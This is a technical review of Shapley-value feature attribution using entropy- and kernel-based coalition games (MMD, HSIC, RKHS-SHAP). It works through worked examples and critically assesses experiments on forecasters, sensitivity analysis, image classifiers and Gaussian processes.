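The nearest-neighbour method assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it needs a large sample when there are many outputs. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, show that the bias of the standard version typically shrinks too slowly in four or more dimensions. With twelve outputs, halving the main part of this bias takes 64 times as many samples. They also give a weighted version that avoids this problem when the distribution is smooth enough.

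The method is also less accurate when outputs are strongly dependent (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014, *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*). It assumes that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, but strong dependence places them close to a thin line or surface. The estimate then tends to be too low, and the number of samples needed to correct it grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

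The third estimator uses a Gaussian copula, which models the dependence between outputs without restricting each output's own distribution. It estimates those distributions separately, transforms every output to a standard normal scale and measures the correlations on that scale. This works for skewed outputs but captures only dependence that correlation can express. Singh and Póczos give an example in which one variable is the square of another plus noise, and the Gaussian copula treats the two as independent even though they are clearly dependent. More generally, *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence* (2009) shows that a Gaussian copula gives a lower bound on mutual information, so with plenty of data this estimator tends to underestimate dependence.

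Koenen and colleagues tested the estimators on versions of DeepAR with three kinds of one-step distribution, using between 50 and 2,000 sampled paths. They calculated the reference values from DeepAR's own formulas. With normal steps, the normal fit and the copula were both accurate, and the nearest-neighbour method improved more slowly as the number of paths grew. With heavy-tailed Student-t steps, the normal fit got worse as the sample grew. Small samples bias its estimate downwards, and this bias had hidden part of the error. The copula reduced this problem. Some errors cancelled in the Shapley values because they were the same for every coalition.

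### Four features with known roles

The first experiment uses a process with four normally distributed outputs and four independent features:

- X1 moves only the mean.
- X2 changes the variance, with a larger effect on later outputs.
- X3 changes both the variance and the correlation.
- X4 changes only the correlation.

Koenen and colleagues explain an input at which neighbouring outputs have a correlation of about 0.92. X1 scores zero. In the separate game, X2's scores follow from the variance formula and rise from 0.36 bits for the first output to 1.44 for the fourth. X4 scores zero in that game but, as expected, has the largest negative scores in the sequential game.

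Koenen and colleagues also call X4's cross-component contribution negative, which must be a slip. X4's separate scores are zero, so by their own formula this contribution is its joint score with the sign reversed. The joint score is negative, so the contribution is positive, which is consistent with X4 making the outputs more dependent.

The experiment confirms that the games separate the effects they are meant to. It was an easy test, because the researchers used the true process as the model and calculated every entropy exactly.

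### Bike rentals through the day

The second experiment uses a trained NGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees and here outputs a multivariate normal distribution. It predicts bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. from eight features, including the weather at 6 a.m., the previous day's rentals and the day of the week.

On the workday that Koenen and colleagues examined, low morning humidity reduced the uncertainty of nearly every daytime block. The sequential scores for humidity were smaller because the earlier blocks already contained part of the same information. On a weekend day, the 6 a.m. temperature lowered the joint entropy but strongly increased the dependence between blocks. If the blocks tend to be busy or quiet together, the day's total could have become harder to predict. An analyst who saw only the joint score would miss this and conclude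 that the temperature made the day more predictable.

Across the test set, whether it was a working day strongly influenced the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint uncertainty. Humidity and temperature showed the opposite pattern. Nobody knows the correct scores, so these results illustrate what the games can express but don't measure their accuracy.

### DeepAR and Chronos

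The last experiment compares two forecasters on electricity use in twelve two-hour blocks. DeepAR was trained on this dataset and uses a normal distribution for each one-step prediction. Chronos (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) had no training on this dataset. It sorts numbers into bins, treats each bin as a word and uses a language model trained to predict the next word, so its distributions can have almost any shape.

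Koenen and colleagues grouped the inputs into six players: the hour, the weekday, the month and three stretches of the past week. They explained forecasts from 100 starting times, sampling 1,000 paths for each completed input, and summarised the results with a cross-component share:

share = Σ_j |φ_j(TC)| / ( Σ_j |φ_j(joint)| + Σ_j |φ_j(TC)| )

For the two switches above, this is 0.68 / (1.68 + 0.68), or 29%.

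DeepAR and Chronos were about equally accurate, with mean absolute errors of 0.127 and 0.13 relative to each series' average load, but Chronos had a much higher cross-component share. The copula and nearest-neighbour estimates were both close to the reference for DeepAR, but they disagreed substantially for Chronos, which had no reference to compare them with.

Koenen and colleagues conclude that the share distinguishes the two classes of model whatever the cause of the disagreement, and that it indicates how much joint structure a forecaster has learned. The ranking holds under both estimators, but the size of the gap is unknown. The comparison covers only one model from each class and one dataset, so the difference may be specific to these two models.

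The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the share measures how much the features change the dependence, not how strong the dependence is. If ρ were always 0.92 in the two-output example, the outputs would have 1.35 bits of mutual information at every input, but every cross-component score would be zero. DeepAR's lower share could mean that the dependence between its outputs is strong but varies little with the features, or that the features have a large effect on its variances.

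Noise may also affect the comparison. Ansari and colleagues say that Chronos ignores time and date information, so the three calendar players should score zero for it. Any nonzero scores come from sampling error, and these errors don't cancel because the share adds up absolute values.

A better reference for Chronos seems possible. Chronos assigns a probability to every bin at each step, so one could average the entropies of these distributions over sampled paths, as for DeepAR, and adjust for bin width. Koenen and colleagues used only the sampled paths.

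### Forecasters without a joint distribution

Many newer forecasters output only separate quantiles for each time step, not a joint distribution. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 as examples. One can turn the quantiles into paths by drawing each step independently or by using the same rank at every step. If the quantiles describe continuous distributions, the total correlation is zero with the first method and infinite with the second, although the model's output is the same.

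Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) offer a more realistic method in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*. They add a Gaussian copula whose correlations are based on how closely each value in the series' history follows the one before. The resulting paths were often at least as good as those from step-by-step sampling, and much faster to generate. But cross-component scores for these paths would describe the added copula, not the forecaster, so Koenen and colleagues exclude such cases.

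PathFM generates whole paths, so the joint game is meaningful again. Yao and colleagues also score forecasters on the quality of their paths, including how values vary together over time. Scoring DeepAR and Chronos this way could show whether the dependence in their forecasts matches the data, which neither the cross-component share nor the mean absolute error can show.

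## What changes when the coalition value is a kernel quantity?

Kernel quantities are easier to estimate than entropies, but they change what the scores measure. Most of the work on kernel-based scores comes from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's uncertain inputs affect its output. In this report's terms, the inputs are the features and the simulation is the model.

### Shares of variance

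The best-known game in this field uses variance:

v(S) = Var( E[Y | X_S] )

One possible coalition value is the part of Y's variance that the features in S explain. In 2014, the statistician Art Owen proposed using Shapley values to divide the explained variance among the features, and researchers call the resulting scores Shapley effects.

If the features are independent, the analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the explained variance into a part V_A for every group A of features. A single feature's part is what it explains alone. A pair's part is what the two features explain together, minus what each explains alone. With these parts, the Shapley effect has a simple formula:

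φ_j = Σ V_A / |A|, summed over all groups A that contain j

The features in each group share its joint effect equally. A feature's score therefore lies between what it explains alone and the sum of all the parts that involve it, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) points out. Dividing these two limits by the total variance gives the first-order and total Sobol' indices, the standard scores in sensitivity analysis.

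In the noisy-switch example, X1 explains 0.0625 of the variance alone, X2 explains nothing alone, and together they explain 0.125. Their Shapley values are 0.094 and 0.031, or 75% and 25% of the explained variance.

The ANOVA formula no longer holds when the features are dependent, and generalisations of it can give negative scores. Shapley effects remain non-negative because an extra feature can't reduce the explained variance. Owen and Prieur give an example in which Y = X1, and X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. X1 scores 1 − ρ²/2 and X2 scores ρ²/2. When ρ ≠ 0, the usual lower limit for X1 is above the upper one, because X1 explains a variance of 1 alone but adds only 1 − ρ² if X2 is already known. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines further cases in which dependence breaks these limits.

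Dependence can also make the ranking misleading. Barr and Rabitz (2022), in *Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set*, use the model Y = 3X1 + 2.1X2 + 1.9X3, where every feature has variance 1 and only X2 and X3 are correlated, at 0.8:

| Feature | Variance explained alone | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| X2 | 56.0% | 31.4% |
| X3 | 54.8% | 30.2% |

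X1 has the highest Shapley effect, but someone who can measure only one feature learns least from it. X2 and X3 score lower because they share credit for the variance that either could explain. Barr and Rabitz recommend deciding what to measure by choosing the most informative feature first, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. Here that order is X2, X1, X3.

A more basic limitation is that the variance game, like the ordinary prediction game, depends only on the mean of Y. Z therefore scores zero again in the earlier example, where Y is normal with mean X and variance Z². Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) also include games based on the whole distribution of Y, such as the MMD game.

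### From one variance to many

Da Veiga defines the MMD game by how far knowledge of X_S moves the distribution of Y:

v(S) = E[ MMD²( P(Y), P(Y | X_S) ) ]

Expanding the squared distance gives a form that is easier to interpret:

v(S) = E[ k(Y, Y_S) ] − E[ k(Y, Y') ]

Here Y and Y_S are outcomes from two cases that have the same values of X_S but are otherwise independent, and Y' is the outcome of an unrelated case. The coalition value is how much more similar two outcomes are when their cases share those values.

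Mercer's theorem connects this game to variance. It says that a continuous kernel on a closed, bounded set of outcomes is a sum of products:

k(y, y') = Σ_r φ_r(y) φ_r(y')

Each φ_r is a transformation of the outcome. For one of them, the first average in the game is E[ E[φ_r(Y) | X_S]² ] and the second is E[φ_r(Y)]². Their difference is a variance, so

v(S) = Σ_r Var( E[φ_r(Y) | X_S] )

The MMD game is a sum of variance games, one for each transformation of Y. Since Shapley values are linear, a feature's MMD score is the sum of its Shapley effects on all the transformations. The linear kernel yy' has only one transformation, Y itself, so its MMD scores are the ordinary Shapley effects.

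The kernel (1 + yy')² uses three transformations of Y: a constant, √2·Y and Y². In the example where Y has mean X and variance Z², the expected value of Y² is X² + Z², so Z now has an effect. X scores 1/6 from √2·Y and 4/45 from Y², for a total of 0.256, or 74% of the combined score. Z scores 4/45 (0.089), all from Y², which is the other 26%. A Gaussian kernel uses infinitely many transformations and responds to any change in the distribution of Y.

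When feature j joins the group S, it adds the expected squared MMD between the predictions before and after:

E[ MMD²( P(Y | X_S), P(Y | X_S, X_j) ) ]

Barr and Rabitz use this result, which also holds for dependent features. It is the kernel counterpart of conditional mutual information and can't be negative either.

The earlier contrast between surprise and information gain also has a kernel version. Barr and Rabitz compute two local quantities that both average to v(S). One is the squared MMD between P(Y) and P(Y | x_S), which is never negative. The other is the increase in similarity between two outcomes once x_S is known, which is negative if the outcomes become more varied. In an example from Watson and colleagues, the chance of Y = 1 is 70% at first, 75% after X = 1 and 50% after X = 0. With the match-or-differ kernel, observing X = 0 gives 0.08 by the first measure and −0.08 by the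 second. Observing X = 1 gives 0.005 and 0.045. X is 1 in 80% of cases, so both measures average to 0.02.

### A kernel on the features as well

The HSIC game uses the dependence between the features and the outcome:

v(S) = HSIC(X_S, Y)

This requires a kernel on the features in addition to the one on Y. Da Veiga uses a product with one factor for each feature in S:

k_S(x, x') = Π_j ( 1 + k_j(x_j, x_j') )

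Leaving out an absent feature's factor is the same as setting it to 1, so this is neutral-factor removal. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses the same removal to divide the MMD between two datasets among their variables. The scores identify which variables make the datasets differ, without using an outcome Y.

To see why each factor includes a 1, multiply out the product for two features:

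(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) = 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1·k_2

HSIC is linear in the feature kernel, so the coalition value is the sum of the contributions from these terms. The constant contributes nothing, and the other contributions can't be negative. Adding a feature therefore never lowers the coalition value, even if the features are dependent. A plain product of kernels, without the added 1s, doesn't guarantee this.

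Da Veiga also requires every k_j to average to zero over the distribution of X_j for any fixed value of its other argument. If the features are independent, the k_1·k_2 term then measures only their joint effect. It is zero if the two features have additive effects on the expected value of every transformation of Y. HSIC therefore has an ANOVA decomposition, as the MMD game does, and the Shapley value again splits each group's joint effect equally among its members.

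Few familiar kernels average to zero. *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023) names the Sobolev kernels, a family for features uniform between 0 and 1, as the best-known ones suitable for this decomposition. Da Veiga describes a way to adjust any other kernel:

k_0(x, x') = k(x, x') − E[k(x, T)] · E[k(x', T)] / E[k(T, T')]

where T and T' are independent draws of the feature.

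For a fair bit, the match-or-differ kernel averages 1/2 whichever value is held fixed, so the adjusted kernel is 1/2 when two values match and −1/2 when they differ. If s is 1 for a bit of 1 and −1 for a bit of 0, the factor is 1 + c·s·s' with c = 0.5. Other values of c give other valid kernels.

In the noisy-switch example, code Y in the same way as t = 1 or −1, and keep the match-or-differ kernel for Y. The feature kernel expands into terms for s1, s2 and the product s1·s2, with weights c, c and c². Each term contributes half its weight times the square of its average product with t:

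- The average of s1·t is 0.5, because Y copies X1 half the time and is random otherwise. This term contributes c/8.
- The average of s2·t is 0, so this term contributes nothing.
- The average of s1·s2·t is −0.5, so this term contributes c²/8.

The coalition values are c/8 for X1, 0 for X2 and (c + c²)/8 for both. X2 scores half of the joint effect, c²/16, so its share of the total is

c / (2(1 + c))

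This is 0.25 at c = 1 and 0.167 at c = 0.5. It approaches zero as c shrinks and one half as c grows. In general, with factors like these, a joint effect of m features has a weight of c^m. Changing the feature kernel therefore changes how much interactions count, even when the model and data stay the same.

At c = 1, the HSIC game is the same as the MMD game. The factor is then 2 when two values match and 0 when they differ, so only cases with identical feature values count as similar. Da Veiga proves that, for continuous features, the HSIC game approaches the MMD game as the feature kernel becomes narrower, provided the kernel is also weighted to offset differences in how common the feature values are.

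Both ANOVA decompositions require independent features. Recent applications keep this condition, such as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026), which uses the HSIC version for models whose outputs are regions of space. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) instead develops HSIC indices for correlated features, with augmented kernels that ensure adding a feature never lowers the value.

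### Bits or similarities

The shares of the full-coalition value in the noisy-switch example show how much the choice of game matters:

| Game | Value of X1 alone | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.377 | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| MMD | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| HSIC, c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| HSIC, c = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

Mutual information gives X2 more credit than MMD does because it gives less weight to partial knowledge. Moving a belief from 50% to 75% covers half the distance to certainty. MMD squares the distance, so this step is worth a quarter of the full step, whereas under mutual information it is worth only 0.189 of the full bit. X1 alone therefore accounts for a smaller share of the total under mutual information, which leaves more for the joint effect.

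The MMD row doesn't depend on the kernel used for Y. Suppose that two distributions of a binary outcome give Y = 1 probabilities of p and q. Their mean embeddings differ by (p − q) times the difference between the vectors for 1 and 0, so

MMD² = (p − q)² × [ k(1,1) − 2k(0,1) + k(0,0) ]

The expression in brackets is the same for every coalition, so it cancels from the shares unless it is zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, every such kernel therefore gives the same shares as ordinary variance. For example, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley effects to explain whether a system fails, and an MMD game on that outcome would give the same shares.

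With more than two outcomes, the attribution depends on the kernel. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y = 2X1 + X2, so that Y is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each feature provides 1 bit however the outcomes are relabelled, because mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations of Y. The linear kernel gives X1 80% of the total and X2 20%, since X1 moves Y twice as far. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 reverses those shares.

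Whether this is a fault depends on what Y represents. If the numbers are arbitrary codes for four categories, the distances between them mean nothing, and the match-or-differ kernel is more suitable because it gives equal shares, as mutual information does. If Y is a length in metres, an engineer probably cares that one feature moves it further, and mutual information doesn't measure this. Changing metres to feet doesn't change the shares from a Gaussian kernel if its bandwidth changes with the unit, but taking the logarithm of Y generally does.

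Mutual information fails for many simulations. Let X1 and X2 now be independent normal variables with variance 1, with Y = 2X1 + X2 as before. X1 alone provides 1.16 bits about Y and X2 alone provides 0.16, but together they determine Y exactly, and specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many bits. Whichever feature joins second adds an infinite amount, so both scores are infinite. Rounding Y makes the scores finite, but as the rounding becomes finer, each feature's share of the total approaches one half.

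The MMD total is finite here. With a Gaussian kernel, it equals 1 minus the average similarity between two independent draws of Y, so it can't exceed 1. If the bandwidth equals the standard deviation of Y, the shares are 77% for X1 and 23% for X2. A much wider kernel gives shares close to the 80% and 20% from ordinary variance, and a very narrow one gives nearly equal shares, as fine rounding does.

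The Gaussian kernel also produces an interaction in this purely additive model, equal to about 27% of the total. Learning X2 first hardly narrows the distribution of Y, but once X1 is known, the remaining spread is small compared with the bandwidth, and learning X2 makes outcomes much more alike. Features can therefore interact in the MMD game without interacting in the model's formula.

### Da Veiga's test cases

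Da Veiga's first test uses the Ishigami function, a standard example with three independent features that affect the output and, in this version, a fourth that does not. X3 affects the output only by changing the size of X1's effect, so its first-order Sobol' index is zero, while its total index is about 0.25. With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 sample points, X3's first-order MMD index was positive, because extreme values of X3 stretch the tails of the output distribution without changing its mean. Interactions were also larger than in the variance analysis for every feature except the inactive one.

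The HSIC indices, by contrast, showed no interactions. Da Veiga suggests that the first-order indices already include so many kinds of influence that only very complicated functions would leave anything for interactions. A simpler explanation is that these indices used a Sobolev feature kernel, for which the average of k_j(x, x) is at most 1/6. For the noisy switch, the same average is c, so the Sobolev kernel acts like a c of 1/6 or less and gives interactions very little weight.

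Two further tests use outputs that aren't single numbers. In one, each run of the simulation produces a probability distribution. In separate Sobol' analyses, the feature X5 explained 65% of the variation in the mean and 75% of the variation in the standard deviation. X5 was also the main feature in a single analysis of 200 samples that used a kernel for comparing distributions. In the other test, the output is the course of an epidemic over time. With a kernel designed for time series, the most influential of the six parameters was the one that sets the initial number of infections. These examples illustrate the main practical advantage of kernels, which is that the same formula works for any output with a suitable measure of similarity.

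Only the fourth test computes Shapley values. Da Veiga trained a random forest to sort white wines into three quality classes, kept four chemical features and modelled the dependence between them. Both kernel games ranked alcohol first, which agreed with the forest's own importance scores. The MMD scores separated the features less clearly than the HSIC scores, and Da Veiga suspects estimation error was the cause.

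The HSIC scores may also be inaccurate, because the paper's estimator uses a simplified formula that is valid only if the features are independent, and here they are not. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the test can't show which of the two sets is more accurate.

### Estimating the scores from one dataset

HSIC is the easier of the two to estimate. One sample of features and outcomes is enough for every coalition, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Estimates can still be unreliable when there are many features. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) reports anomalous indices in a test problem with up to 50 features and 5,000 samples, and traces them to numerical instability in the most common estimator. That estimator pairs each data point with itself as well as with the others. If every factor is 1 plus a Gaussian kernel,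 each factor equals 2 when a point is paired with itself. With 50 features, the product for each of these self-pairs is about 10^15, so they can outweigh the other pairs. The proposed remedy is to tune the kernels.

The MMD game requires outcomes from cases that share the values of X_S. If the simulation takes little compute and the features are independent, one can get these outcomes by keeping X_S fixed, redrawing the other features and running the model again, a method called pick-freeze. Covering every coalition of d features this way takes 2^d runs for each sample point.

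With only one dataset, Da Veiga instead pairs each case with its nearest neighbour on the features in S and averages the similarity of their outcomes. For the Shapley values, Da Veiga uses a different coalition value, the spread of Y that remains when all the features outside S are known. This gives the same scores because it amounts to adding the features in reverse order. It had also proved less prone to bias in the variance game.

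Neighbours are rarely identical, and they tend to be further apart when there are more features to match. Barr and Rabitz avoid them by using regression to predict the mean embedding of Y from x_S. The prediction gives each of the N observed outcomes a weight:

w(x_S) = (L + λI)^(−1) ℓ(x_S)

Here L contains the similarities between all pairs of observed cases on the features in S, ℓ(x_S) contains their similarities to x_S, I is the identity matrix, and λ limits overfitting. The weighted outcomes stand in for a sample from P(Y | x_S).

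They compared the two approaches on Y = X1 + X2 + 2X3, for which the exact values are known. The features were normal and correlated, and a fourth feature, absent from the formula, had a correlation of 0.9 with X3. Across all 15 coalitions and 30 repetitions, the regression had a smaller total error than the nearest-neighbour estimates. Even with 1,000 data points, the nearest-neighbour estimates were too low for coalitions of three or four features. This is only one simple example, but it supports Da Veiga's suspicion about the wine scores.

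Barr and Rabitz also analysed a chemical reactor with eight parameters, several of them almost perfectly correlated. Four of these parameters each accounted alone for no more than 0.3% of the MMD total, but each had a Shapley share between 12% and 16%. Scoring parameters one at a time would have dismissed all four, although together they account for more than half of the total.

### Explaining an image with random masks

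In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) use HSIC to explain how a neural network classifies a single image. They divide the image into 49 patches and create hundreds of copies in which each patch has a 50% chance of being blacked out. For each patch, they calculate the HSIC between the model's output and the bit that records whether the patch was visible. The explanation is local, but it is calculated like a global one, with masked copies of one image as the population. The bits are independent by design, so the ANOVA decomposition applies. The kernel for each bit is the adjusted match-or-differ kernel, so c = 0.5.

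The method scores each patch by its own HSIC, without Shapley averaging, so a patch that matters only in combination with others scores zero, as X2 would in the noisy-switch example. Novello and colleagues find such combinations by subtracting the two patches' individual scores from the HSIC of the pair. A Shapley value would give each patch half of every pairwise effect involving it, plus smaller shares of the effects of larger groups.

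They tested the scores on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, and a lower result is better because it means that the model's confidence falls quickly. The insertion test adds those parts to a blank image, and a higher result is better. The results for one network, ResNet50, include RISE, another method based on random masks:

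| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |

On all four networks tested, HSIC had the best deletion scores of the methods that need no access to the network's internals, but RISE had better insertion scores. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion rewards sharply focused maps and insertion rewards more diffuse ones. They also say that HSIC beat every method with internal access at deletion, except on EfficientNet. Their results contradict this, because SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, did better than HSIC on MobileNetV2 (0.088 against 0.093, where lower is better).

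In a test on 1,000 images with the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC was better than KernelSHAP at insertion (0.658 against 0.646) and worse at deletion (0.088 against 0.070). HSIC took 34 seconds per image and KernelSHAP took 192, mainly because HSIC used fewer than 800 masks while KernelSHAP used 5,000 samples. The comparison doesn't show how KernelSHAP would have performed with as few samples.

The pairwise scores revealed some plausible combinations. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose the pictures because they had strong interactions, so these examples don't show how common strong interactions are.

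They conclude that the whiskers matter even more together than the eye and forehead do, but this comparison depends on the kernel, which weights single patches by c and pairs by c². Raising c from 0.5 to 1 would double the score of the eye and forehead to 16.4 and quadruple that of the whiskers to 36.8. With c = 0.25, the eye and forehead would score higher than the whiskers, at 4.1 to 2.3.

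## How are the predictions of kernel models attributed?

In the methods described so far, kernels compared outcomes or measured dependence. A kernel can also be part of the model that someone wants to explain. A kernel model compares a new input x with each of its n training inputs x_1, ..., x_n and adds up the weighted similarities:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

Training sets the coefficients α_i, which can be positive or negative. Kernel ridge regression, support vector machines and the average prediction of a Gaussian process all have this form, sometimes with a constant added. Most of the methods below require a product kernel, which multiplies together one similarity for each feature, as the Gaussian kernel does.

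RKHS-SHAP, by Chau and colleagues, keeps the ordinary prediction game and uses this structure to compute its coalition values from mean embeddings. PKeX-Shapley, from *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, instead uses the kernel to define a new game, so its scores have a different meaning.

### Coalition values from mean embeddings

Programs usually estimate the coalition values of the ordinary game by filling in the absent features many times and averaging the model's outputs. This step is unnecessary for a kernel model. Since f(x) is the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·), the average of f over a distribution is the inner product of f with that distribution's mean embedding.

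With a product kernel, the embedding splits into one part for the present features, which stay fixed at x_S, and another for the absent ones. Let k_S be the product of the similarities on the present features, and k_rest the product on the absent ones. Marginal removal gives

v(S, x) ≈ Σ_i α_i k_S(x, x_i) × (1/n) Σ_l k_rest(x_l, x_i)

The last factor is the average similarity between x_i and all the training inputs on the absent features. It doesn't depend on x, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every input it explains.

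Conditional removal replaces the equal weights 1/n with weights that favour training inputs resembling x on the present features:

v(S, x) ≈ Σ_i α_i k_S(x, x_i) × Σ_l w_l k_rest(x_l, x_i)

w = (K_S + nηI)^(−1) k_S(x)

Here K_S contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs on the present features, k_S(x) lists their similarities to x, and η limits overfitting. Barr and Rabitz used weights of the same form for the MMD game, but to predict the embedding of the outcome rather than that of the absent features, which RKHS-SHAP predicts.

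This avoids fitting a probability distribution for every coalition, but it doesn't reduce the number of coalitions. For a breast-cancer model with 30 features, Chau and colleagues ran the final KernelSHAP regression on only 10,000 of the roughly one billion coalitions. Under conditional removal, each coalition also requires solving n equations, which takes time proportional to n³ unless one approximates the kernel.

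The method also works for kernels that are not products. The regression must then predict the embedding of all the features, including those whose values are known, which can add error.

### Tests on curved data

Chau and colleagues tested RKHS-SHAP on data with a banana-shaped distribution. X1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 10, and X2 is the quadratic a = (X1² − 10)/b plus normal noise of variance 1. The model has to learn f = a + X2. They drew 3,000 points for each of five values of b from 1 to 100. A smaller b makes the distribution more curved.

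Under marginal removal, RKHS-SHAP and KernelSHAP were equally accurate, as expected, because they compute the same quantity. RKHS-SHAP was much faster in tests with up to 5,000 points, but KernelSHAP had to use the whole training set as background data. Its documentation recommends a smaller sample to save time.

Under conditional removal, RKHS-SHAP was more accurate at every b than a method that fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features. This is to be expected when the curve is pronounced, because X1 and X2 are uncorrelated even though X2 depends on X1, so a fitted normal distribution treats them as nearly independent.

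The comparison is less convincing for the other values of b because the formula for the correct scores wrongly assumes that the average of f given X2 = x2 is 2·x2. That would be true if X2 equalled a, but X2 also contains noise. The best straight-line estimate of the average is 1.995·x2 at b = 1, 1.67·x2 at b = 10 and 1.02·x2 at b = 100. Of the five settings, only b = 1 compares the methods with nearly correct scores.

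Chau and colleagues also explained models trained on six real datasets, the largest of which covered 1.8 million players' matches in the video game League of Legends. The correct scores are unknown, so these examples illustrate the method but can't test its accuracy. For two models trained on the same house-price data, the share of land zoned for large plots was the top feature with a Gaussian kernel but not with a Matérn kernel, another common choice, so the difference came from the models.

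### How stable are the scores?

Earlier research had found that Shapley scores for neural networks can differ considerably between neighbouring inputs, even when the predictions are similar. Chau and colleagues prove a limit on such differences for kernel models. Suppose that no feature differs by more than √δ between the inputs x and x'. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ and marginal removal,

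|φ_j(x) − φ_j(x')| ≤ 2‖f‖ √(1 − exp(−dδ / 2σ²))

Here ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the RKHS, which is larger for models whose predictions change rapidly with the input. If two inputs differ by a tenth of the bandwidth in each of ten features, each score changes by at most 0.44‖f‖ between them. By the same reasoning, the prediction changes by at most 0.31‖f‖, so the bound on the scores is only slightly weaker than the bound on the prediction.

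Neither bound is tight, since a prediction from a Gaussian kernel can't exceed ‖f‖ in size anyway. The result is useful mainly for smooth models and very small changes. The bound for conditional removal has an extra factor, which is larger when the distribution of the absent features depends more sharply on the present ones. This factor is hard to determine in practice.

### Controlling a feature's score during training

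Because a Shapley value is linear in f, one can also restrict a feature's scores while training the model. The Shapley regulariser adds a penalty for large scores of a chosen feature A, so training minimises

loss + λ_f ‖f‖² + (λ_S / n) Σ_i φ_A(x_i)²

The constants λ_f and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties. With squared error as the loss, the coefficients α_i still have a direct formula.

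Chau and colleagues tested the regulariser on five normally distributed features with variance 1. The outcome was X1 + 2X2 + 3X3 + 4X4 + 10X5, and only X4 and X5 were correlated, at 0.9. In the first test, X5 became noisier after training, as might happen if someone replaced a measuring instrument. The ordinary model's error rose quickly with the noise. Models with a marginal-removal penalty on X5 were less accurate without noise, but their error rose more slowly.

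If a model uses the true weights, noise in X5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 adds a typical error of 15. A model that ignores X5 and relies on X4 instead has a typical error of 4.4 at any noise level. Ignoring X5 is therefore better than using its full weight once the noise's standard deviation exceeds 0.44, and the penalty also allows partial reliance on X5. The experiment didn't include simpler remedies, such as adding noise to X5 during training, so it doesn't show that the regulariser is the best protection against noise.

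The second test treated X5 as a sensitive attribute that should not influence predictions. The type of removal matters here. In a linear model, the marginal-removal score of X5 is its weight times x5. Training can make that score zero by dropping X5, but the weight of X4 in the best model would then rise from 4 to 13, because X4 carries most of the same information.

Under conditional removal, X5 also gets credit for the information it carries about X4. X5's score can be zero at every input only if both features have zero weight. In the experiment, the conditional penalty therefore reduced the scores of both features, while the marginal penalty left X4's scores large. A conditional penalty prevents the model from using X4 as a substitute for X5, but it also discourages legitimate uses of X4.

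### Uncertain scores and scores for uncertainty

A Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) uses this distribution to define stochastic Shapley values, which are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Since Shapley values are linear in the model, the stochastic Shapley values are jointly normal too. The mean of each is the Shapley value of the average function, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

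Being uncertain about a feature's score is different from attributing uncertainty to the feature, as the averaged-entropy game does. For example, the model f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel if its unknown weights are initially independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose that the two features are always equal in the data, both 1 half the time and both −1 the other half, and that the outcomes show that w1 + w2 is exactly 2. Each weight is then normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and if w1 is above its mean, w2 is below its mean by the same amount.

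At the input (1,1), the prediction is certain to be 2, but under marginal removal the scores are w1 and w2, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The data don't determine how to divide the prediction between the features.

The coalition value can instead be the variance of f, averaged over the absent features in the same way. It is then 0 with no features known, 2 with only one known, and 0 with both. A feature adds 2 if it comes first and removes 2 if it comes second, so both features score zero for the variance, even though their scores for the prediction are uncertain.

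This is a problem for the ensemble method that Schiller and colleagues tested, which measures a feature's contribution to uncertainty by the spread of its scores. In this example, the method would attribute uncertainty to both features even though the prediction has none.

Conditional removal gives each feature a prediction score of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The uncertainty under marginal removal comes entirely from inputs such as (1,−1), which never occur in the data. A stochastic Shapley value may therefore have a wide range because of the removal method as well as a shortage of data.

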